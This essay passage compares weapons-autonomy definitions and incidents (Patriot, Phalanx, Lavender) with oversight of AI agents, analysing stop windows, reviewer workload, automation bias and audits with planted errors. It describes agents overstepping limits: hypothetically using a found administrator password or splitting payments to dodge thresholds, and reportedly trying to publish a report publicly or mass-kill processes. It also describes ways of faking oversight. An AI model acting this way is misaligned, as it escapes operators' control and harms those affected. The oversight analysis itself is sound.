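Feng and colleagues' five levels describe what a user does while an agent works, but not how broad the task is. Applying both tests to the same three instructions shows the difference.

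| Instruction | Who determines the payees, prompt off | Feng level, prompt off | Feng level, prompt on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund these 12 customers | A person | Roughly L5 | L4 |
| Refund everyone hit by the outage | A person if there is a fixed list; otherwise the agent | Roughly L5 | L4 |
| Refund whoever deserves it | The agent | Roughly L5 | L4 |

With the prompt off, the agent is at about L5 whether it pays 12 people from a list or distributes money according to its own idea of fairness. The level therefore leaves out the fact that matters most about the retailer's exposure, which is whether the agent chooses who gets the money. The weapons line captures that choice but leaves out supervision. It puts an agent with a list of 12 customers in the same category whether a clerk is watching each payment or everyone has gone home, although the clerk could catch a wrong account number.

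Scharre and Horowitz argue that describing a machine as autonomous is meaningless without naming the task. Their example is a self-driving car whose passenger still chooses the destination. In 2016, Roff's database supported the same view. She expected newer weapons to receive "more things and vaguer tasks", which would give them more to decide even if their operators kept the same formal role.

Agent scales leave out the breadth of a task for a practical reason. A developer can design the approval button before selling the product, but customers write the instructions afterwards, and the same agent may get a fixed list one time and a vague request the next. A certificate for the product can't record each instruction. It could record a limit, for instance that the agent accepts only fixed lists of payees, and the customer would have to log the rest. An adequate description of the refund agent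 would give both the clerk's role and the kind of instruction the agent receives.

### Means, side effects and tasks without targets

The line works for refunds because a refund has an obvious recipient. It works less well once an agent has several ways to do its job. Suppose the payment service rejects 3 of the 12 refunds because they exceed a spending limit. The agent might report the problem, split each rejected refund into smaller payments, or raise the limit using an administrator's password it found in an old email. A person chose all 12 customers in each case, but in the last one the agent changed the spending limit without anyone having chosen that.

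In military planning, choosing the means is a separate decision from choosing the target. Sari distinguishes the choice of target from "weaponeering", the matching of a weapon to a target, and from estimates of harm to civilians. By the time a crew launches a missile, people have usually decided what kind of explosive it will carry. An agent with a general set of tools may make the equivalent choices halfway through the task, and each sub-task it invents can have its own objects, such as the administrator's account.

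An agent can also harm things that nobody selected. Weapons can too, and the military doesn't rely on target selection to solve this problem. The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage. But a bomb does most of its harm near where it explodes, so a planner can look at a map and see what else is there. The manager has no similar way to see what else the refund agent might affect. It might slow down the order database for every other customer, or copy 12 people's bank details into a log that outside contractors can read. The manager would not have learned about either problem by approving the names.

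Many tasks, such as writing a market report or sorting out a billing system, have no obvious target. If the billing system counts as the target, then a person has selected it, and the agent is semi-autonomous however much of the system it rewrites. That would make the criterion easy to game, because almost any open-ended job can be described broadly enough to count as a single chosen target.

### Redrawing the line around consequential actions

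A defender of the line could reply that it should apply to the agent's actions instead of its overall task. The counterpart of an engagement is an action with an outside effect, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to a stranger. The question would then be who chose which of these actions the agent takes. A task such as "sort out the billing system" has no clear target, but deleting a customer's account does.

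This version works well for the spending limit. If a manager approves 12 payments with their recipients and amounts, the agent has to ask before raising the limit because the manager hasn't approved that. This version also restores the distinction between a list and a category. "Delete these five duplicate accounts" gives the agent a list, while "delete any duplicates you find" leaves it to decide what counts as a duplicate.

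Deciding which actions are consequential is difficult. Definitions of autonomous weapons have largely settled this by concentrating on the use of force. For AI agents, someone has to list the consequential actions, and the same action can be trivial or disastrous, such as deleting a file that might be temporary or the only copy of last year's accounts. If the agent judges which actions are important enough to need approval, the machine is again deciding what belongs in a category. A fixed threshold avoids that but is easy to evade, since an agent that needs approval for payments above $100 could make five payments of $90. To prevent this, the retailer would have to count the total paid to each customer, and perhaps the total paid to everyone that day.

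The reply is therefore strongest for an agent that affects the outside world only through a few dedicated tools. The harness can recognise a request to the payment service, for example, and compare the recipient and amount with what a person approved. The reply is much weaker for an agent that writes and runs its own code. Such an agent can delete a file without requesting a "delete" tool, and the harness may receive only a request to run a program.

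## Whether a person can stop the action in time

Even if nobody chose a particular target or payee, a person may still be able to stop the machine before it does harm. That depends on whether the abort window, the time in which a stop is still possible, is long enough for the person to notice the action, decide whether it is wrong and carry out the stop. Counting from when the machine starts to act, the window is usable only if:

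*time until the effect is irreversible > time to notice + time to decide + time to act*

The time to notice includes any delay before the action appears on a screen, and the time to act includes however long the stop takes to work.

The refund agent's payments settle after thirty minutes. If the clerk's screen refreshes every twenty minutes and the clerk looks at it every fifteen, a payment can go unseen for 35 minutes, five minutes too long to stop it. If the screen updates immediately, the clerk looks every five minutes and checking an order takes two, the clerk has more than twenty minutes to spare. An auditor therefore has to time the clerk as well as the payment service.

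### What the Pentagon asks of a stop control

Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon with a stop button is still autonomous, but the button can help exempt some defensive weapons from senior review.

The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The definition sets no time limit in seconds. A gun that fires one bad burst could therefore still count as supervised if its operator can prevent the next one. A weapon whose stop control fails whenever its computer crashes should not qualify.

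The directive requires a weapon to break off an engagement or consult an operator if the engagement goes beyond the commander's intended time or area. This rule is more dependable in one respect, because it applies even if nobody is watching the weapon. The refund agent could have a similar rule that makes it stop and ask the clerk if it hasn't finished a batch by 5 p.m.

Lost communications are harder to deal with. The US Department of Defense dropped its 2012 design rule for semi-autonomous weapons that lose their radio link, but the 2023 glossary lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. One could argue that if an operator stops a supervised weapon by radio, the weapon must stop by itself when the radio fails. The directive doesn't state this explicitly, and a programme office could reply that a jammed link is not a failure of the weapon. For the refund agent, the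 retailer can hold all payments whenever the clerk's screen loses its connection.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which resembles the timed veto on the 1978 scale. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

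During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on March 23. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit didn't display. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

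The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal puts it at less than a minute and says they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They would have concentrated on the one that seemed to be heading for them, but they had few ways to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without its headquarters' view of the airspace.

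The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. US investigators found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

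After this loss, commanders tried to add a human check before firing by putting the launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On April 2, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. By Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order led directly to a launch. The interceptor used its own seeker to find a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

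The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on US Central Command's summary of its inquiry, differs from Hawley's account on whether anyone meant to fire. It reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident because their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the standby setting created a pause, but the tactical director ended it without realising.

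An army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. It seems harsh to expect somebody to cancel a launch within seconds when he may not have known he was ordering it.

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war the Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, a fatal mistake on one sortie in 20,000 would destroy about two aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

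The British recommendations were mostly about preventing false alarms. They included better coordination of airspace, a check of each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way that equipment could fail. This was sensible, since the crew cannot control how much time they have to think when a missile is incoming.

After the second loss, the US Air Force took the more drastic step of barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so in Hawley's view this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, although there turned out to be no more missiles to shoot down.

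Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems. He quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have had nothing to do for hours are slower to notice and understand a problem. The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests. He still supports automatic operation against attacks by many missiles at once, because such attacks could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

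### Defending a ship

The Phalanx gun allows even less time. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, it fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If an operator takes two seconds to stop a bad burst, the gun will have fired up to 150 rounds. The operator can't delay firing for long either, since a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds. The operator's most useful decision therefore comes earlier, when choosing whether to enable the gun while friendly aircraft are nearby.

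On June 4, 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri*'s Phalanx hit an American A-6E Intruder instead of the target it was towing. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, a user-compiled record, gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots and puts the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the target was about half a minute behind the aircraft. Both aviators ejected safely. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the Japanese investigation blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain.

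People can also be too slow when the mistake is obvious. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts that the ship fired two missiles at two friendly jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., hitting the first and narrowly missing the second. At 11:25, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that a supposed enemy missile was marked as a friendly aircraft, and someone then said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

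According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Somebody had noticed the problem almost immediately, but the time to decide includes the time for the news to reach a person with authority and for that person to believe it. The same would be true at a company where a clerk spots a bad payment but needs a manager's permission to cancel it.

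### Slowing down an agent

Unlike a missile crew, a retailer can usually slow down its own actions. A settlement delay holds each payment before the money leaves. A staged release limits how many customers an error can reach. The agent might pay ten customers, wait an hour, and pay the next hundred only if nobody has found a mistake. Staging payments this way works well when the same error affects everyone, such as refunds in the wrong currency, but is less useful when each mistake is different.

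A spending cap limits the damage while the clerk is reacting, though it doesn't give the clerk more time. If the agent can pay out at most $600 an hour and the clerk takes 40 minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the retailer loses no more than $400. The retailer can then decide whether $400 is acceptable, which puts a number on the Pentagon's vague "unacceptable levels of damage" in a way that few weapons allow.

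An undo function is useful only if it reaches everything the action has affected. Restoring an old version of a file usually works, but reversing a refund in the retailer's accounts doesn't get the money back from the customer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, someone could have deleted the page, but not any copies strangers had already made.

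Stopping can also do harm. The clerk can cancel a refund with little risk, since the customer will only wait longer for the money. But if someone halts an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some customers may end up in both databases and others in neither. The danger is much greater for a ship's crew that switches off the Phalanx during a real attack. A good stop control for an agent therefore needs to bring it to a safe state, for instance by having it finish or reverse the current record before it stops.

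Feng and colleagues' levels describe which controls a user has, but none specifies how long the user has to use them. At L3, for example, a user may be able to pause the agent at a step and ask for changes, but that control is of little use if the agent sends an email two seconds after deciding to write it.

### How many actions one clerk can watch

Suppose the refund agent issues 200 payments an hour and the clerk needs 30 seconds to review each. Each hour's payments would take 100 minutes to review. Even without a break, the clerk can review only 120 payments an hour, so the backlog grows by 80 every hour.

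The settlement delay hides the problem at first. If the clerk reviews payments in the order they arrive, the 150th payment goes out 45 minutes into the shift, and the clerk finishes checking it at 75 minutes, just as it settles. Every later payment settles before the clerk has checked it, so the clerk can no longer stop any payments despite working at the same pace. Lengthening the delay to an hour only postpones this point until 150 minutes into the shift. The clerk would do better to skip payments that have already settled, although 80 an hour would then settle unchecked.

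More generally, supervisors can keep up only if:

*actions per hour × minutes to review each ≤ number of supervisors × 60*

Two clerks could check the 200 payments, with 20 minutes to spare between them. Alternatively, the retailer could limit the agent to fewer than 120 payments an hour or have the clerk check only the larger ones. If one payment in ten exceeds $100, checking just those takes ten minutes an hour. The smaller payments then need another safeguard, such as a cap on their total.

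The calculation optimistically assumes that the clerk's hundredth review is as good as the first. In an Anthropic experiment, testers approving a coding agent's commands caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. The refund clerk would reach 50 reviews in 25 minutes.

Many agents would be easier to supervise because most of what they do is reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents using its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions an hour would take one or two irreversible ones, which a person could easily check if the software identified them correctly. This doesn't make the refund clerk easier to supervise, because every refund is irreversible once it settles.

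### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy also measured how long people let Claude Code work and how often they interrupted it. A "turn" starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

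| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action goes ahead without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a less flattering conclusion from the same figures, that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

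The data don't show whether users can stop harmful actions in time, because they don't include how many such actions users missed or whether the interruptions came soon enough. Most interruptions were probably not emergency stops. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue by themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

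Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. The Pentagon requires something similar of a weapon that can't complete an engagement as intended. An agent can stop this way even when the user isn't paying attention, but only if it recognises that it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

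These figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. The data on turns and interruptions come overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can test the results before releasing them, and a Claude model did much of the classification. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action, and it has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules. The argument may still be right, and the load calculation supports it, at least for busy agents. But although the study shows that people have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, it doesn't show that their monitoring works.

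Data from spring 2026 by another company, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, show longer runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that the median Claude Code turn lasted one minute, but turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted 94 minutes. In 83% of those longest turns, the user was active for at most 30% of the time. The two studies define a turn differently, so the increase from 45 to 94 minutes is not a reliable growth rate. Some of the long runs were mostly waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because an automated build and test process hadn't finished.

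By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic. In August the company began making "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. A person watching the screen could not have been expected to stop that command before it ran. The classifier checks actions almost instantly, so it can block those that happen too fast for a person to stop, but in those cases a person no longer makes the decision to stop them.

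### Faking a usable window

If a rule required only "an opportunity to cancel", the retailer could comply by displaying a cancel button for five seconds. It could advertise a 30-minute window that starts when the agent issues a payment, but not show the payment on the clerk's screen until 29 minutes later. It could offer an undo function that corrects the accounts but leaves the money with the customer. Or it could give one clerk a working cancel button and 2,000 payments an hour to watch. Hawley saw a similar problem in air defence, where officials claimed to meet a requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

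Logs would expose some of these tricks. For each action, the retailer could record when the agent started it, when it appeared on the clerk's screen, when it became irreversible and when any attempt to stop it took effect. An auditor would then see the five-second button and the 29-minute display delay. The logs would also show if a bad payment went out on Saturday morning and nobody opened the screen until Monday, long after the thirty-minute window for stopping it had closed.

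But a log with no cancellations could mean either that every payment was correct or that nobody was paying attention. To find out which, the retailer could issue, say, 50 wrong refunds a month to accounts it controls and count how many the clerk cancels before they settle. An outside auditor should choose the mistakes and their timing, because the retailer could otherwise choose ones that are easy to catch, such as a $1 million refund issued when the clerk has little else to review.

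Somebody also has to decide when each kind of action becomes irreversible. For a payment, settlement is a reasonable choice. For confidential data, it should be the moment an outsider can read them, which may be as soon as the agent sends them. If the retailer makes these choices itself, it can record that a person had plenty of time to stop an action when there was never any. Agents that write their own code are even harder to assess, because the log may record only that a program ran for ten minutes, and not that it sent the customer list to a stranger in the first second.

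Logged times would at least help establish who was at fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the Patriot losses among other military accidents, reports that the US Navy initially blamed the crew of the USS *John McCain* for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. A retailer might similarly blame the clerk for failing to cancel a payment, when logged times could show that the payment settled before it appeared on the clerk's screen.

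## Whether a person checks before the action

A stop button lets a person end something the machine has already started, while a permission prompt comes before the action. The refund agent can't pay anybody until the clerk answers, so the clerk doesn't have to cancel a payment before it settles. Systems with this kind of check tend to be classified as less autonomous or subject to less review. On Liu and colleagues' scoring sheet, an agent scores low on autonomy if a person must be in the loop for every action, and the Pentagon exempts a weapon from senior review if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The category stays the same whether the person studies the evidence or approves without reading anything.

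### Presence, approval and verification

A person is present if they are at the controls and could intervene. A person approves an action if it can't go ahead without their consent. A person verifies a target if they check, before the action, that the machine has identified it correctly. Definitions often treat these as the same thing, although each can happen without the others. A clerk can sit at the screen all day without approving anything if the approval prompt is off, or can approve refunds from a phone without opening a single order when it is on. A junior colleague might read every order and find all the mistakes, but have no power to block a refund.

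The law of war includes a separate duty to verify targets. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians or civilian objects. An officer who signs an order without checking the targets has made a decision but has not met this duty unless somebody else checked them.

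To verify a target, a person needs information that doesn't come from the machine's own proposal. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could have refused to fire, but their display showed an incoming missile and they had few other ways to check. The clerk has a similar problem if the prompt says only "Refund $80 to account 4471, lamp arrived broken". The agent wrote that sentence, and could have written the same one after confusing two customers, so the clerk needs to see the order and the customer's original message. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for programmers, Osmani (2026) calls the equivalent mistake "summary substitution" and recommends giving reviewers the code changes, tests and logs as well as the agent's account of its work.

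The person also needs enough time to check. If it takes two minutes to compare a complaint with an order and the clerk has 30 seconds, the clerk can't verify the refund before approving it.

A lack of freedom to refuse is easier to overlook because the "reject" button may still work. A manager might expect 120 approvals an hour, or require a written explanation for each rejection but not for approvals. The agent might also resubmit a rejected refund until some clerk accepts it. An auditor who looked only at the software would miss the pressure from the manager.

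### Standards that leave the amount of checking open

The best-known standards for human involvement in weapons don't specify how much a person must check. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The UN drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in September 2025 governments were still debating what that meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which is equally ambiguous, according to Just Security.

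Suppose two officers approve strikes on similar buildings. One spends an hour comparing the intelligence file with recent drone footage, and the other reads a one-line summary. Both could argue that their judgment was "appropriate" or their control "meaningful", and those terms alone would not prove either officer wrong.

The United States defends the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. At the UN talks, one proposal would have required that people could act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that air defences may face threats that arrive within seconds, when nobody could intervene meaningfully, according to the United Nations transcript. Israel's delegate added that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.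 These are good arguments against a single numerical standard. If a rule required five minutes of checking per target, a ship could be sunk before its crew was allowed to fire, yet five minutes might be far too little before an attack on an apartment block.

The critics accept part of this. The ICRC's delegate agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, and said people must instead control its effects in each attack. But the ICRC wanted all the practical measures in the draft to be compulsory, with only their details varying. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists several, including a chain of command in which a human can assess whether an attack is lawful, and limits on the types of target and the number of engagements. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that users must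 have a functional understanding of the system. Bangladesh worried that letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly" could make their involvement "merely remote or procedural".

The critics have the better argument. Even if the right amount of checking depends on the context, an armed force can write down the amount for each context. A navy could state that its crews need not check individual missiles during an attack, but that a strike on a building requires two independent sources and a named officer who has read both. An inspector could then compare what crews did with what the navy had promised, which is not possible if the navy promises only "appropriate" checking.

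The UN text moved in the other direction. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. By the final session the chair had suggested "control and human judgment". Israel preferred this order because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats then had removed from the text a provision requiring humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

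The adopted report still requires control and human judgment. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate praised its "tremendous progress" on the human element the following week, while Panama's delegate regretted that it had lost practical guidance on applying judgment and control. Russia said that states should choose the forms of control themselves. Under the text, an army can decide that its officers are exercising judgment even if they don't examine each target.

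### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegation of approval without verification concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and rated how likely each person was to be a militant. Early in the war, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

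According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then authorised its wide use for targeting junior militants, and no longer required officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks.

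If that account is right, the army had verified the system but not the individual targets. From a sample, it could estimate that about one name in ten was wrong, but not which ones. If the error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were mistakes. Checking a target's sex would catch only a small share of these, since it can't distinguish a militant from a male relative, a police officer or a man with the same name.

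The number of names helps to explain why an army might take this shortcut. One officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The officers also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, which would have made it harder to refuse any.

The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement published by the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

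Outsiders can't question the anonymous officers, and the military has an interest in denying what they said. But the two accounts of the checking don't entirely conflict, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that the rules require. Records of how long each officer had a file open, and which other files they consulted, would largely settle the matter, but no such records are public.

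Under the weapons definitions, a person who approves a target in 20 seconds may count as having selected it. An aircraft that then bombs the named man is attacking someone an operator has chosen. Lavender is a decision-support system and doesn't fire anything, so it may also fall outside the definitions.

A high rate of targeting doesn't by itself prove that nobody is checking the targets. IANS also relays an earlier Washington Post report that American forces, with help from an Anthropic chatbot, picked out almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If 60 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had about 86 minutes per target. Readers can't draw a conclusion without knowing how many reviewers there were and what information they saw.

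### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion even when better evidence is available. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states to mitigate this bias "as much as possible". Experiments suggest that telling people to be careful is not enough.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to problems. The researchers told them the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

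Experienced professionals make mistakes similar to those of students, who may not care much about a simulated aeroplane. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

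| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These radiologists could see the scan, so they had the independent information a verifier needs. The refund clerk who sees only the agent's summary lacks such information and is in a worse position to catch an error.

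Knowing a little about AI may not help reviewers either. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore lead reviewers to trust an AI system more without checking it more carefully.

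Reviewers also do worse when mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for a tool in pictures of jumbled objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Human approval may therefore be less reliable for catching an agent's last few errors. As the agent improves, the clerk sees fewer wrong refunds and may become more likely to miss each one.

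### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents have produced the most data on how people respond to permission prompts. Before auto mode became the default in Claude Code, the agent could usually read files freely under the usual settings, but had to ask before editing them or running most commands. The user could allow the request once, allow that kind of command from then on, or refuse and explain what to do instead.

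A user who allows an agent to run one test has approved a particular action. If the user instead allows it to run any Python program, they have approved a category of actions, which includes running programs the agent hasn't written yet. A log might attribute the actions in both cases to the user's permission. In the terms used for weapons, the user has selected a target in the first case and described a class of targets in the second.

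In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. It described the problem as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention because they see so many requests. Osmani uses the same term and adds that all approvals come to feel the same regardless of what they permit. He says tired users also give agents much broader access than the work requires, which he calls "permission laundering". Prompts can therefore leave an agent less restricted than narrow permissions without prompts would.

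Developers have responded by having software handle many approvals. Osmani describes Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that sends requests that would exceed the agent's permissions to a separate reviewer agent. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier for the same purpose. Such a reviewer doesn't get bored, and it can read a long command much faster than a person can. But it may miss the same problems the agent misses, especially if the same company trained both. In March Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

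People may well do worse. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, human testers missed about 83% of planted dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The two tests used different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make automated approval look like a reasonable choice. Automated approval also makes the agent more autonomous, because no person consents to the action. A company should be able to say that its agent has become both safer and more autonomous, which is awkward if the scale treats autonomy as a measure of danger.

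Anthropic's figures for Claude Code showed that users also stop approving each action as they gain experience. Osmani cites a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made roughly 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Osmani takes this to mean that people are moving from doing each step to choosing the direction. That may be an efficient way to write software, but choosing the direction doesn't involve checking any particular step.

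### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic's 93% figure is consistent with users approving requests without checking them, but also with the agent's requests nearly always being fine. Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 40 of which are wrong, and four reviewers each go through the whole batch.

| Reviewer | Refunds rejected | Approval rate | Wrong refunds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
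| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| Rejects 10, all of them wrong | 10 | 99% | 10 of 40 |
| Rejects 40 at random | 40 | 96% | 1 or 2 of 40, on average |
| Makes no mistakes | 40 | 96% | 40 of 40 |

The second reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors and lets 30 wrong refunds through. This reviewer also never rejects a good refund and approves 99% overall, which may look like a sign of a reliable agent and a sensible clerk. The perfect reviewer and the one who rejects refunds at random have the same approval rate. The retailer could distinguish them only if it knew which refunds were wrong, and then it wouldn't need a reviewer.

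Planted errors solve this problem because the retailer knows the right answer to some of the cases. Suppose it mixes 40 fake wrong refunds into the batch, and the second reviewer catches 10 of them. The estimated catch rate is 25%. The retailer can then estimate how many real errors there were:

*real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate = 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40*

About 30 real errors must therefore have gone through, and no one could have learned this from the approval rate. The test puts no money at risk because it happens at the prompt, and the payment software can discard any fake refunds the reviewer approves.

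The estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones. It is also imprecise, since with 40 planted errors, a result of 25% is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Planting more would narrow the range, but Wolfe's results suggest that reviewers would catch a larger share than usual because errors would be more common. A retailer would do better to plant a few each week for several months. It should also count how many valid refunds the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

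Airports have used this method for years. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them, and undercover inspectors try to carry mock weapons through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that American screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. Screeners rightly let nearly every passenger through, so their approval rate would not have revealed these failures.

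An army could run a similar test by adding files on invented people to a list of proposed targets and counting how many of those files its officers approve. It would have to keep the files from reaching a strike crew and avoid using any real person's name or address, because a mistake could kill someone. The result would be far better evidence of whether officers check the targets proposed by a system like Lavender than a directive that tells analysts to be independent.

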